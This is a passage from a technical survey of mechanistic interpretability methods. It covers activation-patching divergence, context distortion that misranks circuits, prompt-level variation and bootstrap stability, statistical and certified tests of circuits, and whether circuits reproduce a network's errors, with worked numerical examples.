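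They also found divergence in practice with three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of distributed alignment search. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the conclusions drawn with these methods. Copying a whole head's output avoids divergence within that output, because the network produced it on some prompt, but its sum with the rest of the residual stream may still be new.

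#### When divergence is harmless

Divergence has no effect on a layer's output if the layer's weights map the unnatural part of the activation to zero. It can also be harmless if later computation uses only part of the information. For example, if a variable affects the output only through its sign, changing it from 5 to 2 leaves the output the same, even if the change produces a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

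A finer explanation has to meet a stricter standard, because a change that cancels out by the end of a layer can still have effects inside it. Such a change can mislead someone who makes claims about individual weights or steps within the layer, but not someone who treats the layer as one unit.

#### When divergence misleads

Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, which read an activation (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄):

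- Unit 1 computes max(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5, 0).
- Unit 2 computes max(x₂ − 0.5, 0).
- Unit 3 computes max(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, 0).

The network adds the three results and outputs class A if the total is positive. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the classes' means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
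| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A₁ and A₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch gives the expected answer for both B inputs, but for B₁ the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*. The dormant neuron discussed earlier is a related case, because the misleading patch changes something that stays constant in ordinary runs.

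They point out that moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the A examples removes the effect. But in this network that point is the mean of A₁ and A₂, which gives a total of 0 even though both A inputs give a positive total. The mean is therefore also a poor guide to how the network recognises A. Inserting A₁ or A₂ itself would be a better control.

A patch can also change the network in a way that shows only in other contexts, so a test in one context would miss it. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and an input from the surrounding context. The patched B₁ still gives A when the context value is below 0.75 but switches to C above that. With their weights, no natural input in the table gives C until the value exceeds 1.25.

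#### Detecting divergence

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting reward models, automates part of this check. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's ordinary activations and measures how far a patched activation lies from the mean, relative to the usual spread in each direction. By default, it flags distances above 2. It then labels the divergence harmless if the patch's effect is under 10% of the original difference between outputs, and pernicious otherwise.

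The cutoffs for distance and effect size both need care. In a 64-dimensional Gaussian, an ordinary activation is typically about √64 = 8 from the mean, so a distance cutoff of 2 would flag almost everything. Researchers can set this cutoff using ordinary runs that they did not use to fit the distribution. A large effect doesn't prove that a patch is misleading, because patching an important component should have a large effect.

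A more direct control uses ordinary prompts on which the variables have the values the patch was supposed to create. The researcher inserts the component's activation from one of those prompts in place of the artificial one. If the mismatch disappears, the artificial activation probably caused it. If several natural activations give the same mismatch, the explanation is more likely to be wrong.

Grant and colleagues use a similar idea during training, penalising distributed alignment search when its patched activations differ from the average of natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with less divergence also tended to work better on classes left out of training.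 The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but cannot rule them out, and the averages it targets can also be unnatural.

### Context distortion

Replacing signals outside a circuit can disrupt the circuit's own components by changing their inputs, even if the replacement is harmless where the researcher makes it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *context distortion*.

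The choice between mean and zero ablation can reverse the ranking of two circuits. Suppose one circuit contains the neuron from the start of this section but not the head that supplies the constant 2. Another circuit of the same size contains a weaker neuron, which outputs 1 when a name repeats and doesn't need the constant. When a name repeats, the first neuron outputs 2 if everything outside the circuit is set to its mean but 0 if it is set to zero, while the weaker neuron outputs 1 in both cases.

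Geng and colleagues call a reversal *misranking* when the faithfulness score F prefers the circuit that does worse on a separate measure of behaviour, Q. For a better circuit B and a worse circuit W, this means:

Q(B) > Q(W), but F(W) > F(B)

F is the negative of the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full network's, measured on 100 prompts. Q is the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit's answer matches the full network's, except in the year-completion task, where it is the share of answers that are late enough. Outside the circuit, Q always uses activations from other prompts, while F uses either those, mean activations or zeros.

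#### Misranking without a search

To separate scoring from searching, Geng and colleagues started with known circuits and randomly swapped some of their components for the same number from elsewhere in the network. They swapped anywhere from a single component to 75% of the circuit. They used four tasks in language models and ten in InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits.

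Misranking occurred in all 14 tasks. When F used activations from other prompts, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. Replacing activations with zero instead raised the rate on the year task from 4.4% to 53.4%. No replacement was consistently better than the others. When Geng and colleagues compared the original IOI circuit with its altered versions, F misranked 33.9% of pairs using mean activations and 3.9% using zero.

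Many reversals were small. On the language-model tasks that used activations from other prompts, the median loss in Q was 1 percentage point, or about three answers out of 300. Some of these cases may be due to chance or to the difference between comparing probabilities and counting answers. Still, 333 of the 2,879 reversals reduced Q by at least 5 percentage points.

#### Misranking after a search

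Geng and colleagues then compared circuits from four search methods. EAP and ACDC were introduced earlier. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points between the clean and corrupted runs, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. For the language-model tasks, the table shows how often F ranked the worse of two equally sized circuits from the same method above the better one.

| Search method | Other prompts | Mean | Zero |
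| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

With activations from other prompts, the average loss in Q among these reversals was between 0.9 and 2.0 points. Using logit or probability differences instead of KL divergence gave similar overall rates, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the problem.

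Because Q uses activations from other prompts, the higher rates for the mean and zero are partly a result of the setup. They show that the replacements give different results, but not that activations from other prompts give the right ranking. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without using the same mechanism.

#### Restoring the context

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, they selected 100 reversals that appeared on both sets of prompts and led to a loss of at least 0.5 points. They kept both circuits in each pair fixed but restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the full network. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals to restore, then checked the successful ones on new prompts.

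This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which F had used activations from other prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough. The context clearly can determine the ranking, but the search makes so many attempts that some rankings might flip by chance. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it turns a right ranking into a wrong one.

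Geng and colleagues don't propose restoration as a new faithfulness score, because restored signals may contain information that the circuit should have computed itself. They call for rethinking both circuit search and evaluation. They suggest, for example, that future methods record which outside inputs a circuit relies on and test whether the sources of those inputs belong in it. They leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

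Restoration can still help separate distortion from a missing part. A researcher who finds an outside signal that repairs the mismatch can then replace that signal with its mean. If the repair still works, the circuit needs a constant input, as the neuron in the example does. If the repair works only with the value from the current prompt, the signal carries information about the prompt, and the explanation probably omits something.

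### Choosing a level by faithfulness

Geng and colleagues compared circuits of the same size in the same units. Comparing levels of abstraction is harder because a finer description usually keeps fewer connections. Testing it therefore replaces more of the network, which creates more opportunity for distortion.

The copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are a clear example of a mismatch that comes from the intervention. In the three larger models, keeping only the selected edges and setting the rest to zero gave an accuracy of at most 0.5%, while keeping all the outgoing edges of the same components gave 35% to 90%. The edge-level test had zeroed 71% to 95% of the edges, so this difference doesn't show that whole components are the right units. When the removed edges were set to their mean values instead of zero, the edge-level circuits had an accuracy of 14% to 68%.

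The choice of replacement activations also affected the paper's conclusion about specialised edges. Edges had a slight advantage on their own frequency band, which was statistically reliable in every model when the replacements came from other prompts, but not when they were the mean or zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* takes this as evidence against real specialisation. That may be right, but in the larger models the baseline or the whole circuit had almost no accuracy left, so a small advantage would have been hard to detect.

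A fairer comparison uses a separate baseline for each level. The researcher compares an edge-level circuit with random sets of the same number of edges, and a component-level circuit with random sets of the same number of components. This shows how much of each score comes from choosing the right parts and how much from keeping more of the network intact. If the preferred level still changes with the replacement value, faithfulness alone is not a good reason to choose either level.

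### Variation between prompts

A mismatch can also come from using too few prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small varied between prompts. The standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact patching (a *coefficient of variation* of 0.5) and often larger than the mean for EAP's gradient estimates (a coefficient above 1).

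To see how this affects circuit search, they used *bootstrap resampling*, repeatedly drawing new datasets from the original prompts with repeats allowed. Across three tasks and three models, pairs of circuits found this way had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical edges. Circuits from newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts had an overlap of about 0.8. The bootstrap results may have varied more because each sample leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts.

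Method settings could matter even more. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, some combinations of estimator, averaging method and replacement value produced circuits whose overlap with the median circuit was below 0.1. But this is weak evidence that good circuits would vary as much, because the IOI circuits in this comparison had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full network on at least 69% of prompts.

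Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of noise added to GPT-2 small's input. The overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2, so a result at one noise level may not hold at another. They recommend varying the intervention and reporting how stable the circuit is. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger standard, a guarantee that the circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

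#### How large must a noising-denoising gap be?

Méloux and colleagues don't study the gap D − R directly, but their results allow a rough estimate. If a researcher measures both scores on n independent prompt pairs, random variation alone will usually produce a gap no larger than:

1.96 × (standard deviation of D − R across pairs) / √n

The table applies this to a component with a mean D and R of 0.5 each, assuming that the two scores vary independently.

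| Prompt pairs | Variation of exact patching (0.5) | Variation of EAP (1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

A gap of 0.5 would be clear even with 20 pairs. Detecting the gap of −0.06 calculated earlier for the position signal would require at least 130 pairs with exact patching. These figures are only a guide, because whole heads may vary less than single edges and D and R may rise and fall together.

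Estimating the variation from the experiment itself is safer. The researcher draws bootstrap samples of the prompt pairs, calculates D, R and the gap for each sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. Calculating the scores from each sample's average logit differences avoids dividing by the near-zero distances that single pairs can have.

The samples should be prompt pairs, not individual runs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched the last word of a line of verse to see whether the next rhyme would change. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest effect was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.72. The interval is wide because the 100 runs came from only five pairs of prompts.

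Testing many components also produces false positives. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so about seven would pass a 95% test by chance even if none had a real gap. A simple way to remove most of these is to measure the selected heads again on new prompts.

Variation between prompts can also be a sign that the explanation is too coarse. If a head's effect is large when "John" comes first and small when "John" comes second, averaging over both orders makes the head look noisy, when its effect depends on name order, a variable the explanation omits. To distinguish an omitted variable from chance, researchers can sort the prompts by features such as name order, then check whether the pattern holds on new prompts.

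## How should a mismatch test be designed, and how do existing tests compare?

Researchers can usually explain away a mismatch after an experiment by blaming a backup head, an unnatural activation or an unlucky set of prompts. Writing down predictions beforehand makes this harder. The procedure below combines published methods but is not itself a published protocol.

1. State the explanation's boundary, units and variables.
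2. Write down the D and R it implies for single units, for groups of units and for the rest of the network. Decide how large a mismatch must be to count.
3. Fix the prompts, the replacement values and the output metric. Set some prompts aside.
4. Noise and denoise every unit and group on the list.
5. Compare the circuit with random circuits of the same size.
6. If a prediction fails, merge units, split them or extend the boundary.
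7. Test the revised explanation on the prompts set aside.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for similar preparation in interpretability generally. They ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions that could reveal it, and the explanations those interventions cannot tell apart. By their standard, an ablation that changes a behaviour is evidence about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but it doesn't yet establish that the behaviour has a unique location.

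### Three heads, two of them interchangeable

Suppose a language model completes "The opposite of hot is" with "cold". (The example and its numbers are invented.) A researcher thinks three heads in one layer and a later MLP are responsible. Head A detects that the prompt asks for an opposite, head B signals that the answer must differ from the given word, and head C fetches "hot". The MLP produces "cold" only if it receives all three signals.

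The corrupted prompt is "The colour of snow is", and the metric is the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "white". The metric is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, a difference of 5.0. The researcher uses 100 such pairs, takes replacement activations from the other prompt in each pair, and counts any mismatch above 0.2. In every run, the researcher fixes the three heads and the rest of the network at clean or corrupted values but lets the MLP recompute, because overwriting it too would hide how the heads combine.

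If the MLP needs all three heads, corrupting any of them should break the behaviour, and only restoring all three should bring it back.

| Patched | D predicted | D measured | R predicted | R measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** |
| B and C | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** |
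| A, B and C | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| The rest | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The four values in bold are mismatches. Together they show that the MLP needs C and either A or B. The boundary looks about right, because the rest of the network contributes only 0.1, which is within the tolerance. If the rest had contributed 0.5, the researcher would have looked for a missing component before changing anything else.

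A and B each score zero under both noising and denoising, like any irrelevant head. Noising one has no effect because the other still works, and denoising one has no effect because C is still corrupted. A search that patches one unit at a time would discard both heads, even if it combined noising and denoising as Chen and colleagues do. It would leave only C, which restores nothing by itself.

The table covers every combination of three heads and the rest, which takes 14 runs per prompt pair in addition to the clean and corrupted runs. With larger circuits, researchers have to choose which groups to test, and the best are those for which rival explanations predict different scores. In this example, denoising A and C together distinguishes "needs all three" from "needs either".

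The researcher can also check whether C carries the given word by changing only "hot", using "The opposite of tall is" as the corrupted prompt and "short" as the competing answer. A and B should then have no effect. C should have D and R near 1, because the other heads carry the same signal in both runs. If C scores near zero, it probably carries something other than the given word.

### Comparison with random circuits

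A circuit's score means little unless it is compared with the scores of random sets of components. In the example, suppose the researcher draws 100 random sets of three heads from the same layer and the best has R = 0.15. The proposed circuit's R of 0.9 is then clearly not due to chance. The random sets come from the same layer because heads in some layers affect the output more than others.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 5% significance level with 100 random circuits, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. Only 29 random circuits are needed if it beats them all, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

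Beating random edge sets of the same size is an easy test to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 copying circuits beat all 100 random edge sets of its size, although the circuits often shared fewer than half their edges with one another. The comparison can rule out luck as the explanation for a circuit's performance, but it gives no grounds for choosing among circuits that all do much better than chance.

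Software can make these checks easier to repeat. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a library from the company Lexsi Labs that runs six diagnostics on a circuit and compares it with matched baselines. The library scores components or neurons, so a researcher would still have to supply the variables and the predictions.

### Revising and retesting

Both of the earlier repairs for interchangeable heads fit the table. The *merged* explanation treats A and B as one detector of requests for an opposite, and the *either-or* explanation keeps them as separate detectors. To compare them, the researcher turns to held-out prompts that say "The antonym of hot is", with these results:

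| Test on the new prompts | Merged | Either-or | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D for A and B together | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D for A alone | No prediction | 0 | 0 |
| D for B alone | No prediction | 0 | **0.9** |
| R for A and C | No prediction | 1 | **0** |
| R for B and C | No prediction | 1 | 0.9 |

The either-or explanation fails because A responds only to the word "opposite", while B responds to both wordings. The merged explanation passes, but it predicted only one of the five results. A better explanation gives each head its own variable, the presence of a particular word for A and the type of request for B. It needs to be tested on new prompts, perhaps with "reverse", because it is based on the results from the "antonym" prompts, which cannot also confirm it.

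A low score on new prompts may come from a poor circuit search rather than from the prompts themselves. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found on a different version of the IOI task scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, while the circuit found on those sentences themselves scored only 0.07. Searching for a second circuit on the new prompts helps show how much of a low score is due to transferring the first circuit.

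### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Besides the comparison with random circuits, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three stricter tests.

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full network should be equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The test allows the probability to be between 0.4 and 0.6.
- *Independence.* After the circuit's removal, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full network's scores.
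- *Minimality.* Removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

These tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, so the true circuits are known in both cases.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr (two circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
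| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing the equivalence test doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit differs much from the full model, because the test measures only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt fails, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. The IOI circuit could therefore fail because of a small but consistent shortfall.

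Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the data did not refute the claim. With few enough prompts, almost any circuit would pass. The researchers acknowledge they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference.

The minimality failures are easier to interpret. The researchers could remove about half of the year circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness, so both circuits include more edges than they need to reproduce the output. Some of the extra edges may be backups that a complete circuit should contain.

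All four circuits from trained networks did better than random ones. The IOI and year circuits were more faithful even than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges. This is less impressive than it seems, because missing one important edge can lower a circuit's score, and a random circuit of that size would contain all of a 20-edge circuit only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if edges were drawn independently.

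The removal results were less consistent. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random set of edges from outside the circuit. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the network, removing the docstring circuit no longer did distinctly more damage. For IOI and year completion, removing the circuit did more damage than replacing the whole network's activations with corrupted ones, which corresponds to a D above 1. This did not happen when activations were replaced with zeros. The researchers conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

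### Rewarding performance or rewarding a match

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark ranks search methods instead of testing one circuit. Each method produces circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. The benchmark calculates the faithfulness ratio f at each size and summarises the results in two ways.

- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
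- The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

Suppose one method finds circuits with f = 1.3 at nearly every size, and another finds circuits with f = 0.95. The first scores better on performance, with a CPR of about 1.3, but worse on distance, with a CMD of about 0.3 against 0.05. A circuit that reaches 1.3 by leaving out the Negative Name Movers, for example, omits components that an explanation of what the network does should include.

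Both areas weight circuits by the range of sizes they cover. Circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges cover less than a tenth of that range, so the scores depend mainly on large circuits that are hard to interpret. The curve itself is more informative than either area for judging a small explanation.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to use a known IOI circuit and measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where 0.5 is chance. Exact patching of each edge had given an almost perfect CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, where random circuits averaged 0.75. But it scored only 0.28 on the ranking test, below the random ranking's 0.44, while a variant of EAP-IG scored highest, at 0.81. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because it is slow, and so was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge alone. Testing parts one at a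 time can give a poor picture of the whole even when each measurement is accurate, as with heads A and B.

A separate part of the benchmark tests variables, using interchange intervention accuracy for most tasks. For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. In Gemma-2 2B, patching along trained directions gave the predicted output for these two variables 79% and 95% of the time on average across layers, compared with 43% and 62% for patching the whole vector. The two variables therefore seem to be at least partly separable.

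The benchmark found little evidence for a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Results for Gemma were at chance, and those for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were slightly better. The network may not use that variable, or the methods may have failed to find it. The tests of variables also exclude every pair of prompts where the network gets either answer wrong, so they cannot show whether an explanation accounts for the network's errors.

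### Certifying a whole range of replacements

Ordinary tests try only a few replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. They call a circuit *patching-robust* if it meets this condition for every reference input x:

‖circuit(x, with the rest set to α) − network(x)‖ ≤ δ

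Here α is any set of activations that the rest of the network can produce on inputs within a chosen region, and δ is the permitted error. The check joins the network to a copy of the circuit. The network processes any input from the region and supplies the copy with activations from outside the circuit, while the copy processes x.

They tested this on small image classifiers, with neurons or convolutional filters as the units. Circuits found using zero or mean replacement met the condition in 33% to 63% of cases. A search that checked the condition at every step always found circuits that met it, and these circuits were about the same size. This search took about 3 to 90 minutes on average, while the zero and mean replacement searches took less than a second.

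A certificate shows that no other value from the same region would change the result. It does not cover values outside the region, and current verification software cannot handle large language models. The condition also involves overwriting only the parts of the network outside the circuit, so it does not show whether the circuit's own parts are too coarse or too fine.

Removing parts one at a time can miss redundancy, as an example from Hadad and colleagues shows. A network combines its nodes with XOR to output x₂. In one circuit, v₁ carries x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both carry x₁ and cancel each other. Removing any one node gives wrong answers, so each seems essential. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves only v₁, which gives the right answer. The minimality test described above also removes edges one at a time, so it could miss such redundancy too.

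### Networks with known circuits

A researcher can judge these tests more directly on a network whose circuit is known. Tracr networks have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained networks. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small transformers trained to use chosen circuits.

Gupta and colleagues build on interchange intervention training, which makes the same swap in the network and in the intended algorithm, then penalises differences between their outputs. Suppose one node of a three-node network is meant to compute 3x + 2. The training swaps only that node's activations, so the other two nodes can learn to affect the output too. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swap the activations of nodes outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output.

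In the benchmark's 16 main networks, swaps inside the circuit always had the predicted effect on the test data, and swaps outside it never changed the answer. The benchmark revealed differences between search methods that earlier comparisons could not detect. ACDC clearly did better than a method that learns which nodes to keep, EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, and ordinary EAP did poorly.

The circuits are known only at the level of abstraction used in training. In the IOI network, each step of the algorithm corresponds to a whole layer with four heads, and the training does not specify how the computation is divided among those heads. Components outside the circuit can still supply a constant, so setting them to zero might break a circuit that is correct by design.

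These networks would be good for calibrating the procedure at the start of this section. A researcher could take a known algorithm, deliberately merge two of its variables or split one, and count how often the test detects the change. The trial should use swapped activations. Its results would apply most directly to networks of similar size, and could also help researchers choose between faithfulness scores, which Geng and colleagues found can rank a worse circuit above a better one that the search has already produced.

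### Do circuits reproduce errors?

An explanation of what a network does should also cover its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by scoring circuits separately on prompts the network answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong. *Correct agreement* is the share of correctly answered prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the network, and *error agreement* is the share of wrongly answered prompts on which it gives the same wrong answer.

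For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 generated prompts. The circuits were scored on all 884 errors and 10,000 of the other prompts.

| Circuit | Mean: correct | Mean: errors | Other prompts: correct | Other prompts: errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
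| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With mean replacement, the circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the network's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. There are only two names to choose from, so a coin toss would reproduce half of the errors. When the network was wrong, the circuits usually gave the right answer. The three automatic searches optimized for matching the network's whole output distribution, including its errors, so the training objective alone doesn't explain the gap.

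This problem is hard to see in standard scores because the network rarely makes errors. The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 and agrees with the network on about 98.8% of all prompts. A program that always outputs the right name would agree on 99.1%, even though it would reproduce none of the network's errors.

#### Results on other tasks

Some circuits reproduced errors about as well as correct answers. On docstring completion, where the small network was wrong on 35% of prompts, an EAP-IG circuit with mean replacement reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. The manual circuit reproduced 35.8% of errors and 77.1% of correct answers. Using activations from other prompts instead of means shrank the manual circuit's gap between the two, but mainly because its agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2%, so a small gap can mean that a circuit reproduces both poorly.

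Zhang and colleagues also tested six combinations of model and task from the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. On difficult science questions, Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the prompts used to find its circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced only 54.4% of the errors, compared with 80.3% of the correct answers, so a shortage of errors during the search cannot be the only cause of the gap.

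Errors may be close calls that any small change would reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer for which the network's preference was about equally strong. On IOI, the 26-head circuit still reproduced 94.9% of these correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. For Llama on the difficult science questions, the circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, which is below the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. Close calls therefore explain some of the gaps on other tasks, but not the one on IOI.

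#### Attempted remedies

Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised error agreement on IOI from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement. Taking replacement activations from errors also helped, but adding a constant to the logit of the repeated name helped at least as much. That constant makes the circuit choose the wrong name more often but doesn't explain why the network chooses it.

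Adding components was a better remedy. Zhang and colleagues started from the 26-head circuit and searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position for ones that recovered errors with little loss of correct answers. They added 63 and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors.

| Circuit | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
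| Original, with a constant favouring the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |
| Original, with matched random additions | 17.3% to 41.3% | Not given |
| Original, with the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |

The selected additions clearly beat both controls. The median for random additions was 29.3%, so about a quarter of the improvement might come from keeping more of the network intact. The larger circuit recovered 137 errors and lost 106 correct answers, a net gain of only 31 prompts in 26,000, which would barely show in overall agreement. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the 0.5-point limit the researchers had set.

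### Omitted components or a coarse description?

The improvement from adding heads suggests that the IOI circuit includes too few heads to explain errors. The way these added heads work shows that the circuit's description is also too coarse.

Zhang and colleagues traced how the 137 recovered errors arise. The added heads change what the S-Inhibition Heads read from the second occurrence of the repeated name. Transferring only this change to the Name Movers' queries in the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. The original circuit therefore already contained the components that write the wrong name, but they were missing an input.

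That input depends on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. In the original explanation, the S-Inhibition Heads carry the repeated name and its position, neither of which depends on the object. Adding heads to the explanation would not account for these errors if those remained its only two variables.

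Five heads in the first layer form a second route by changing how the network represents the correct name. Transferring the resulting change in the Name Movers' keys reproduced 35 errors. Here too, the omitted heads affect the answer through components already in the circuit.

The algorithm "discard the repeated name and output the other one" always gives the right answer, so an explanation based on it predicts none of the network's errors, whichever heads carry out the algorithm. This is acceptable if the explanation only has to cover how the network succeeds at the task, but explaining everything the network does on these prompts requires at least one more variable.

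Like faithfulness, error agreement cannot by itself show whether the circuit's boundary or the explanation's variables are wrong. A researcher can test the boundary by adding components while keeping the variables fixed. To test the variables, the researcher can patch the existing components between prompts that the explanation treats as equivalent, such as two sentences with the same names but different objects. If this patching changes the answer, the description merges cases that the network processes differently.

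Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting correct agreement and error agreement separately, at several circuit sizes, along with the number of errors and the replacement method. They consider reproducing errors necessary but not sufficient for a full explanation, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason. The check also requires a network that makes enough mistakes, so they left two tasks out of the benchmark because the test sets contained only five and seven errors.

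The table below compares this check with the other tests, including those from earlier sections.

| Test | What it overwrites | Both directions? | What counts as failure | Tells level errors from boundary errors? | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procedure in this section | Units, groups and the rest | Yes | A score outside the tolerance | Yes, if the prompts vary each variable separately | Doubles with each unit unless the researcher selects groups |
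| Sorting edges into gates | Single edges | Yes | No pass mark | No, it shows how edges combine but not what they carry | At most twice a one-way search |
| Interchange interventions | The parts assigned to a variable | Yes, if prompts swap roles | An output the explanation did not predict | Partly, but a flexible map can hide both | Low for whole heads, higher for trained directions |
| Causal scrubbing | All parts, using inputs the explanation treats as equivalent | No | A loss of performance | Partly, but it misses variables that are too fine | Many runs, each combining many inputs |
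| Hypothesis tests | The rest or the circuit | Separate tests for each | A statistical threshold | No | 100 random circuits and 1,000 to 10,000 edge removals |
| Circuit-model distance | The rest, at ten sizes | No | No pass mark, lower is better | No | One evaluation per size, plus the search |
| Certified patching | The rest, over a continuous range | No | Any value that shifts the output too far | No | About 3 to 90 minutes per circuit in small image networks |
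| Error agreement | The rest | No | A different answer from the network's | No, it needs follow-up patching | Low, if the network makes enough errors |
| Recovery of a known circuit | Depends on the search method | Depends on the search method | Wrong or missing edges | Only at the level used in training | Usually 1 to 8 hours to train each network |
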